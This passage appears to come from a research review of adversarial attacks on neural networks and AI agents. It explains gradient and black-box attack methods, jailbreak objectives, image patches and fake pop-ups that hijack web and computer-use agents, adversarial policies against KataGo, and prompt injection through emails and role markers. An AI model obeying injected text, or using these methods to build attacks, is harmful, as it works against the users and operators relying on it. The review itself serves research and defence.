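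### Features that share directions

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and much research suggests that networks represent a feature as a direction in that space. A layer of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to distinguish 1,000 categories from 512 numbers, so some of its directions must overlap. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions, while keeping each one roughly readable, is called superposition.

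Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, then a reading of feature j gives

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "fur" by 0.05, then strengthening each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for fur, although the picture contains no more fur than before.

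In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial data for which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. Gradient search found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. When they widened the layer enough to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

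The researchers also built image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Overlap between output classes explains much less about attacks on networks with a wider layer. But it can also arise without a narrow layer. When the researchers strengthened weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, the network used fewer dimensions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

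Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and robustness affect each other. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could vary only robustness, and they estimated superposition indirectly from how well a second network could reconstruct the activations using a few features at a time. Robust versions were easier to reconstruct, which fits the theory that superposition makes networks vulnerable.

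The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper overstates their evidence. They acknowledge that they can't measure how much superposition contributes to a real model's vulnerability, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude that it is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary. Superposition is also compatible with the other accounts. A network could use overlapping directions to store the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, and an attacker could still exploit them by adding up many small changes.

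### Impossibility results

Other researchers have asked whether any classifier could avoid the problem. Ilyas and colleagues list several arguments based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces as rivals to their own account. A simple case shows how these work. Assume that an input consists of n values that vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume also that a classifier errs on a share p of these inputs. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the share of inputs that lie within distance t of an error is at least

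Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 1%, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. With 150,528 values a typical input has length 388, so a change of 2.33 is about 0.6% of it. The classifier's design doesn't enter the calculation, and greater accuracy helps little. With one error in a billion inputs, the distance that covers half of them is still only about 6.

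The theorem is proven, but its assumptions don't hold for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible ones. The bound also doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, though no theorem guarantees that training will find it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers one family of networks rather than every classifier, and its result about "most" of them allows exceptions.

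For language models, one argument that a triggering prompt must exist, of the type that Vassilev and colleagues cite, treats the model as a mixture of two text generators, G, which behaves well, and B, which behaves badly and has a small weight α. After a prompt s, the odds that the next text comes from B are

α/(1 − α) × B(s)/G(s)

where B(s) and G(s) are the probabilities that each generator would have produced the prompt. Let α be one in a million, and suppose the attacker can write sentences that are four times as likely under B as under G. Each sentence multiplies the odds by four. Ten sentences make the odds about even, and fifteen make them about 1,000 to 1. Training that cuts α to one in a billion forces the attacker to write only about five more sentences.

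This argument assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture, that the attacker can keep finding sentences that favour B, and that the prompt can be long enough. Limiting the length of incoming text could therefore help defend against the attack. The argument does not show how hard such a prompt would be to find.

### Searching with gradients

An attacker with white-box access can search with gradients. The aim is the quantity inside the definition of adversarial robustness, the largest loss over the set S(x) of permitted inputs. The fast gradient sign method takes one step towards it. Projected gradient descent, the standard stronger method, takes many smaller ones:

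next x = Π[ current x + s × sign(∇ₓ L(f(current x), y)) ]

The attacker computes the slope of the loss at the current image and moves every pixel by a small step s in the direction that raises the loss. The operation Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Recomputing the slope after each step lets the search follow a curved path that a single step would miss. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps and restarted the search five times, since a search from one starting point may get stuck. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker instead lowers the loss for that label.

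Gradient search can fail on a model that is still vulnerable. In Biggio and colleagues' tests, neural networks at first seemed much more secure than the other PDF detectors. For many malicious files the networks' scores were almost flat, so the slope gave the search no direction. The researchers then added a term to the objective that rewarded resemblance to known legitimate files:

minimise g(x) − λ × (density of legitimate files near x)

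Here g is the detector's score and λ sets the weight of the new term. That term gave the search a direction even where g was flat, and many more files got past the networks, which showed that the original result had reflected a weakness of the attack.

### Searching over text

Text is harder to search than images because tokens are discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can't make a word slightly more like another word. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and the attacker can compute slopes for these. But an improved list usually matches no token in the vocabulary. Moving to the nearest real token may lose the improvement, because the slope describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a token is a large one.

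The attacker also needs something to optimise, since a language model doesn't produce a single label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the usual objective for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something it has learned to refuse. The attacker picks a target reply y\* with T tokens and searches for added text S that makes this reply as probable as possible:

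minimise over S: − Σ (t = 1 to T) log p(y\*ₜ | q, S, y\*₁ … y\*ₜ₋₁)

Here q is the attacker's request, and each term is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the target, given everything before it. In an attack on the email assistant, the target could be a tool call instead of a sentence.

The number of possible texts is enormous. Llama 3 8B, a public language model, has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁰² sequences of 20 tokens. Biggio and colleagues had already faced a small version of the problem, because a PDF can't contain half a keyword. They chose the possible change that best matched the gradient. Attacks on text can use gradients in a similar way to shortlist promising replacements, then run the model on each candidate to see which ones help. This takes far more computation than an attack on an image.

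The objective also only approximates what the attacker wants. A model may produce the start of the target reply and then refuse, so an attack can fail even when the loss is low. The model may also carry out the request in words that the objective doesn't reward, so a high loss doesn't prove that the model is safe.

### Searching without the model's internals

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) divides black-box attacks by what the system returns. If it returns a score, the attacker can estimate the score's slope by changing an input slightly in both directions and comparing the results. Doing this for each of an image's 150,528 values would take 301,056 queries, so practical attacks change many values at once in random directions. If the system returns only its decision, the attacker can start from an input that gets the wrong answer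 and move it gradually towards the desired input, keeping each change that preserves the error. Both methods need many queries, which a service can limit or detect.

An attacker can also train a second language model to write the attacks. This attack model produces a text s, the target agent reads it during a simulated task, and the attack model earns a reward R if the agent does what the attacker wanted. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, then changes the attack model's weights θ to

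maximise over θ: E[ R(the agent's actions after reading s) ]

Training an attack model with rewards requires no gradient from the target, so it works on a whole agent with its scaffold and tools. The reward can also depend on the attacker's real goal, such as a file arriving at an outside address, instead of a target reply. Training is hard to start if only one text in 100,000 succeeds, because the attack model almost never receives a reward to learn from. Designers can give partial credit, for example when the agent opens the right file but doesn't send it. After training, the attack model can write new attacks with little compute.

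People can also find such inputs by trial and error, reading the agent's response, guessing why an attempt failed and rewriting the input. They can use their knowledge of how organisations work and what developers train models to do, which gradients don't contain. Zhang and colleagues, following earlier work, describe two weaknesses of safety training that jailbreaks exploit. A prompt can create a conflict between the model's safety training and its training to follow instructions, or it can use a kind of text that was common in the model's original training data but rare in its safety training. Someone who understands either weakness needs no mathematics to look for prompts that exploit it.

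### Why attacks transfer

An attacker who can't search for adversarial inputs on the target model may be able to find them on another model, because some inputs that fool one model also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues found limited transfer between small networks. Adversarial digits made for one network fooled a larger one of similar design 6.6% of the time, and those made for the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later showed that a single, barely visible change can make a network misclassify most photographs, and that it also works well on other networks.

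Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights and similar linear behaviour, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. They would not agree that often if adversarial inputs lay in isolated pockets particular to each network. Averaging twelve networks didn't solve the problem. When the researchers altered digits to fool only one of the twelve, the average still misread 87.9% of the altered digits.

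Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks share a weakness because they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. They altered pictures to fool one network, relabelled them to match the alterations, and trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs also fit this account, since they come from one network's quirks and rarely fool other networks.

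Stevinson and colleagues controlled the shared structure directly by using artificial data. When the features in the data were unrelated, networks arranged their directions differently in each training run, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some features tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When a common pattern linked all the features, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. The networks were very small, but the experiment shows how training data alone can make separately trained models fail on the same inputs.

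Attackers can find inputs that fool a model even when the model doesn't allow gradient search. Decision trees, for example, have no useful gradients because their outputs change in sudden jumps. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, notes that an attacker can train a smooth substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them on the tree.

The experiments on transfer used images, simple counts or artificial data, so they are evidence about language models only by analogy. But the conditions for transfer are often present, because developers train many language models on overlapping collections of web text. The NCSC warns about products derived from a public model. To attack such a product, an attacker doesn't need a substitute model and can run a gradient search on nearly the same weights, unless the developer has changed them substantially.

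## How can an altered image or an opponent's odd moves defeat an agent?

Many web agents pair a commercial language model, whose weights are secret, with a smaller public model, called a captioner, that describes the pictures on a page. The captioner makes the agent more capable, but an attacker can download it and run a gradient search for image changes that make it write a false description. Someone selling a bicycle could alter the photograph in the listing this way, and the commercial model would then read the false description as part of the page.

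### An altered product photograph

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works, using 200 tasks they wrote for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. In each task, a user gives the agent an honest goal, while an attacker who is also a member of the site wants something else, such as a particular product in the user's basket or a false statement about a price. The attacker can change one image, which fills less than 5% of the page, and can shift each pixel value by at most 16/256, a common standard for changes that people don't notice.

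The researchers used projected gradient descent, with a target caption in place of a wrong label. The captioner produced the attacker's text in 92% of cases. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V then did what the attacker wanted in 67% of tasks, and one built on the newer GPT-4o did so in 31%. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o did better because OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Both models are long out of date. The test favoured the attacker because every run started on the page with the altered image, which a real agent might never open.

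When an agent doesn't use a public captioner, the attack has to transfer from other models. The researchers altered the image to mislead four public CLIP models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text, hoping GPT-4o would make the same mistake. The attack succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and in 10% when it saw only the screenshot. The attack was difficult partly because the image was small. In a synthetic test, success rose from 29% to 55% as the image grew from a sixteenth of the screenshot's size to half. Adding accurate text about the same product lowered those rates to 13% and 38%. Agents that work on phone screens, where one picture can fill much of the view, may therefore be easier to attack.

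### When a second model checks the first

Developers often add components that review the agent's work. In a reflection agent, an evaluator model reads the record of an attempt and decides whether the agent has met the user's goal. If not, it writes a comment and the agent tries again. In a tree-search agent, the main model proposes several actions and a learned value function scores them.

To find out whether such components help, Wu and colleagues developed Agent Robustness Evaluation. It treats the agent as a graph in which each component passes its output to the next, and gives each connection a value between 0 and 1. This value is the highest attack success rate that the output on that connection could cause if no later component were attacked. For the agent with GPT-4o, the connection from the captioner to the main model has a value of 0.92, because 92% of captions carried the attacker's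 text. The connection from the main model to the web page has a value of 0.31, so GPT-4o blocked about two thirds of the attacks that reached it. A component that lowers the value makes the agent safer, but a new component may also receive the attacker's material and give the attack another way in.

The researchers compared these cases by giving each component either an honest caption or one from the attacked captioner. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal.

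| | No added component | Added component not attacked | Both models attacked | Only the added component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Tree search | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

An evaluator with an honest caption rejected some of the bad attempts, and the agent's second try was usually harmless. When the evaluator had the false caption too, it accepted more bad attempts and sometimes rejected good ones, with comments that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal.

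The extra computation in tree search gives an attacker more chances to succeed if the value function that chooses among the proposed actions is also compromised. Suppose that each proposed action has a one in ten chance of serving the attacker. Among three independent proposals, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A sound value function would give that action a low score, but a misled one could pick it every time it appears.

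The favourable results depend on an accurate description of an image that the attacker controls, which a deployed agent has no obvious way to get. Asking GPT-4o to caption every image separately and override conflicting text cut the success of the captioner attack almost to zero. But this takes many more model calls, and the CLIP attack still caused GPT-4o to produce false captions 38% of the time. Paraphrasing untrusted text lowered the success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

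### Patches and pop-ups on a computer screen

Computer-use agents work from screenshots of the desktop and send mouse clicks and keystrokes, so anything on the screen becomes part of their input. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes malicious image patches, regions of the screen with small adversarial changes that look harmless to a person. The researchers put these patches in a desktop background and in a picture on social media. An agent that captured a patch in a screenshot could then carry out a series of harmful actions, though the attacker had never touched the computer. If those actions included sharing the post, other people's agents would encounter the patch, and it could spread like a computer worm.

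A patch that changes the agent's next output doesn't always achieve the attacker's final goal. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained patches intended to make agents run commands on the user's computer. They placed the patches on web pages they controlled and on a local copy of a programming site, and tested five publicly available models. Of 600 online cases, 20.3% succeeded from start to finish. In some of the successful cases, the agent ran the malicious command in a terminal and then went back to the user's task, so a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed the attack.

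Attackers can also use images that people can plainly see, such as fake pop-ups. An advertisement is a realistic place for one, because an attacker can buy space on someone else's site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tests a defence against fake pop-ups in advertising banners and against images optimised, starting from plain white, to trigger one chosen action. Other attacks are harder to see. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack that hid faint text in screenshots read by the Comet browser. It also cites one whose instructions became visible only after software had shrunk the picture, so the model received a different image from the one the user saw.

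### Defences against an attacker who adapts

AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, tests defences against pop-ups that look like routine notices. A pop-up might ask the agent to sign in again, pass a security check or allow notifications. The harmful part is the address behind the button, which is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. The researchers combined six pop-ups with three outcomes (downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in page, or granting a permission) on imitations of ten real websites. That gave 180 pages for computer-use agents, which see only the screenshot, and 180 for browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm was raised.

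The computer-use agent and the browser-use agent both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Some defences were detectors that examined the page, one checked each proposed action against the user's task, and others added warnings or worked examples to the agent's prompt. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked, but not its weights. After each failure, a language model revised the pop-up's wording and background, with at most ten tries per page. On average, the attacks succeeded in 91.87% of runs against the computer-use agent across ten defences, and in 91.99% against the browser-use agent across eleven.

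Those averages are weaker evidence about adaptation than they seem. With no defence, the original pop-ups already succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs. Most of the defences hardly changed those rates, so an adaptive attacker had little left to gain.

Adapting the attacks made a large difference where a defence had worked. SnapGuard, a detector that looks for unusual visual patterns and action-related phrases, had held the original pop-ups to a 15.9% success rate on the browser-use agent, but adapted pop-ups succeeded 80.6% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a measure of image complexity, and plain borders in the screenshots had set off many of them, so its good first result had little to do with recognising deception. On the computer-use agent, worked examples in the prompt had held the original attacks to 36.9%, but adapted attacks reached 69.8%. Against DeAction,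 which checks proposed actions, adaptation raised the success rate from 60.9% to 88.3% on the computer-use agent but only from 70.4% to 74.1% on the browser-use agent, where DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs.

Zhang and colleagues then trained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. The original pop-ups no longer succeeded at all, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser-use agent and to 38.9% for the computer-use agent. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. If two notices look identical but lead to different addresses, no model can learn to distinguish them using only the screenshot. Part of this weakness therefore lies in the scaffold, which could look up the address before the agent clicks.

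The pages also worked on two other small models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. The benchmark didn't include the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how often the pages would work on them. A person in a hurry might also click some of these pop-ups.

### Cameras in the physical world

A robot or a self-driving car sees through a camera, and some robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. An altered road sign or a printed patch could in principle mislead such a model as an altered photograph misleads a web agent. But the attacker of a web page knows almost exactly which pixels the agent will receive. A printed patch looks different from every distance and angle and in every light, so its designer has to search for a change δ that works across many views:

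maximise over δ: E over views T of [ log p(the attacker's target | T(x + δ)) ]

Here T stands for everything that happens to the picture between the printer and the model. The patch may also have to work in many successive frames, since misreading one frame may do little harm if the model reads the next one correctly. The patch needn't be invisible, though, because people ignore stickers and graffiti and might not worry about a strange pattern on a sign. A high success rate on stored images or in a simulator doesn't show that an attack would work under these conditions, and the screen attacks above aren't evidence about physical machines.

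In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out another limit on the attacker. Pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a car's camera records, but only through physically possible actions. They can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The researchers tested, entirely in simulation, whether an attacker under that restriction could defeat a trained agent just by behaving oddly in front of it. Their experiments started the study of adversarial policies.

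### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

Game-playing agents usually learn by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. An idealised form of self-play ends in an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real training does not guarantee this, because the program meets only opponents that play much as it does.

To find an adversarial policy, the attacker freezes the victim and trains only the other player. This turns a contest between two learners into a problem for one, because the victim is now just part of the environment. In state s the attacker chooses an action a, the frozen victim chooses its own action from its fixed policy v, and the game moves to a new state s′. The attacker looks for the policy π that maximises its expected total reward:

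maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with the victim's actions drawn from v

The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Reinforcement learning can solve this problem if the attacker can play against the victim many times. The method suits real systems because developers often test a model and then freeze it before release. A win by the trained attacker shows that the victim is at least that weak, but a better attacker might still win where this one loses.

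Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid and four-legged robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim.

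The researchers tested whether the blocker's posture was the cause by replacing the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant value, which effectively blinded the runner to the blocker. Against the normal blocker, the runner's losses rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversarial blocker, however, the blind runner won 99% of the time, which showed that the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of the time.

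The attack didn't always work well. In a sumo game, a player who falls loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down. It learned to kneel instead, which worked against one victim in 88% of matches but did worse than normal opponents against two others. The attack also did poorly in matches between four-legged robots, whose joints gave the attacker only 15 numbers to manipulate instead of 24. This fits the general finding that attacks get easier as the attacker controls more of the input. Training a runner further against its adversary cut the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary then beat the retrained runner by tripping it.

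These victims were far from expert, and they observed joint positions and forces rather than camera images. A more capable agent might not have had this weakness, and Go offered a way to test this.

### A superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search explores possible continuations. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits. With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

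Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An ordinary Go program searches ahead assuming that its opponent plays as it would. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan for the victim's mistakes. The attacker needs to query a copy of the victim but doesn't need access to its weights. Because the attacker started from random play and would have lost every game against the full program, the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

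The first successful attacker used a quirk of computer scoring. It got the Go program KataGo, playing without search, to pass when passing ended the game in a loss, and it won 99.9% of the time. The researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

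The new attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network treats the ring as safe when it isn't. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo improved slowly with more search. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

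The attacker beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, but the attacker itself plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records a convincing win over it by Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go. The match wasn't entirely fair, because the attacker planned its moves as if Wang were KataGo, but the researchers expect it would have lost anyway.

People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several Go programs. The computer attacker was less effective against other programs, winning 6.1% of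 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had planned its moves around KataGo's replies, and these programs replied differently. A person who understood the method could adjust.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to teach the program to resist the ring attack by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

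Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points. David Wu had suggested that this network judged the safety of groups by a local method that failed on large rings, so the researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, in which any point can directly influence any other. They estimate that the new program plays at the level of top humans when given enough search.

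| Defence | Attack trained against it | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
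| The same program | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each program resisted the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds of this training, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but a small change to the stones inside the ring defeated it again. People hardly notice such changes, which don't make the position any harder for a human to defend. In the attack without a ring, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

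The defences did make attacking harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power and that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but nobody has yet assembled such a collection.

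The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. On positions from 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The convolutional network's result shows that the weakness can arise without self-play, perhaps because large rings are rare in human games as well. The mixed network's lower rate suggests that architecture matters to some degree. However, the positions were fixed and came from games against KataGo, and every program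 in the table above had also withstood old attacks before a new one beat it.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the new networks analyse games much better at about the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. But better play on ordinary positions isn't a reason to expect a newly trained attacker to fail.

Another option is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a two-player fighting game, using the same method of training an exploiter against a frozen policy. When the two players had only learned alongside each other, the exploiter won 96% of the time on one side and 91% on the other. Training against a pool of past and specialised opponents made policies harder to exploit, but human players could still beat the resulting programs fairly consistently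 with simple tactics, such as a defensive stance and well-timed low kicks.

### From Go to language-model agents

KataGo shows that an agent can become very good at its task without becoming robust. Go should also have been an easy place to achieve robustness, because the attacker can only make legal moves, the rules never change, and perfect play does well both on average and against an attacker. Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will be harder to achieve in more open-ended work, which would include reading email and browsing the web.

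The inference has weak points. Language models learn from much more varied material than KataGo did, including many descriptions of fraud. An office assistant can also stop and ask its user, whereas KataGo has to choose a move every turn. The attackers in these experiments needed a great many games against an unchanging copy of the victim, with a clear result at the end of each. A company running a commercial agent can make that difficult by limiting queries or replacing the model, but a person who has learned a trick on one system may need only a few tries on the next.

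With extra search, KataGo lost less often but could still be beaten, probably because the search relied on the same mistaken network. The web agents' evaluators and value functions failed in a similar way when they received the same false caption. In both fields, defences that stopped a known attack often failed once the attacker could adapt to them.

Developers can warn a language model in words, which they can't do with KataGo. A short explanation is enough to protect a novice from the ring attack. In the visual tests, though, warnings did little. GPT-4o followed false captions just as often when its prompt told it to trust the screenshot over conflicting text. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents whose prompts warned them about injected instructions or pop-ups completed the harmful action slightly more often than agents with no warning. The models in both tests were small or old,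 and a stronger one may benefit more from the same warnings.

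## How does text that an agent reads take over its actions?

Ordinary sentences can be enough to control the email assistant, without altered pixels or a trained opponent. This is possible because the model predicts its next token from everything in the prompt, no matter who wrote it.

### From an email to a tool call

Suppose the manager asks the assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scenario from a public attack competition. The inbox contains a fake marketing email with instructions for the assistant to mark a different message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the manager gets a summary without that message and misses the deadline.

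As usual, the scaffold joins the developer's rules and tool descriptions (d), the manager's request (r) and the fetched inbox, which includes the attacker's email (e), into one sequence. Leaving out the model's own earlier tool call, the probability that it next generates a particular output y, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, is

p(y | d, r, e) = p(y₁ | d, r, e) × p(y₂ | d, r, e, y₁) × …

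The email appears in every factor, alongside the rules and the request. Even an honest email must change these probabilities for the summary to mention it. The attacker's text raises the probability of the tokens that form a call to the mark-as-read tool. If the model outputs that call, the scaffold runs it like any other valid call. Scaffolds usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same email may not work every time.

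Attackers in the competition had more information than a stranger would have. They saw the whole conversation up to the injected text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. In most scenarios, they also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer, since that is often all a user reads.

The idea of prompt injection dates from 2022. Willison's post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, cited in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), appeared on 12 September that year. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) credits the concept to a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro, who showed that simple inputs could replace an application's goal or make it reveal its hidden prompt. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023.

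### Role markers

The scaffold surrounds each message in the prompt with special tokens that label it as the developer's instructions (the "system" message), the user's request, the model's private reasoning, its reply or the output of a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these labels to a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they were given, so a model given a sum might write another sum instead of the answer. People got answers by typing the labels "User" and "Assistant" into the prompt, and developers later replaced those labels with reserved tokens that ordinary code inserts.

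Developers now use the same tokens for security. They train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user's and the user's outranks anything a tool returns. But nothing inside a language model checks permissions before it generates a tool call, as an operating system does before a program opens a file. The tool marker affects the output, as does everything else in the prompt. Its effect comes from the training examples, where the text after it was usually material to work with, while the text after a user marker was usually a request to fulfil.

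The strength of the effect differs between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models system and user messages that conflicted over formatting, wording or style. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user's, and for others the channel made no difference. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that Qwen 3 models tended to follow the order of the messages, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models tended to follow the developer's message. The real role marker made gpt-oss considerably more likely to follow that message, but did not guarantee it. When the developer's message came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time. When the same words came last in a user message, with a plain-text label in place of the real role, it followed them between 54% and 63% of the time.

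### How models infer who wrote a text

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether training teaches a model to use the markers. They trained Llama 3 8B to treat everything in the user's message as data, using only harmless examples so that it couldn't memorise attacks. Its resistance to one set of attacks rose from 10% to 90%. But when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared.

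The model had also learned to favour text near the start of the prompt. On one test, placing a few general sentences before the key instruction cut its performance from 100% to below 50%. The researchers then changed only the numbers that encode each token's position, and again the model gradually stopped treating the system message as an instruction.

In another experiment, the team trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the instruction hierarchy and tested it before and after with prompts that included a sentence telling it to ignore its constraints. The sentence should affect the model only when it is in the system message. Before training, the model refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After training, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence, presumably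 because it learned to refuse whenever the sentence appeared.

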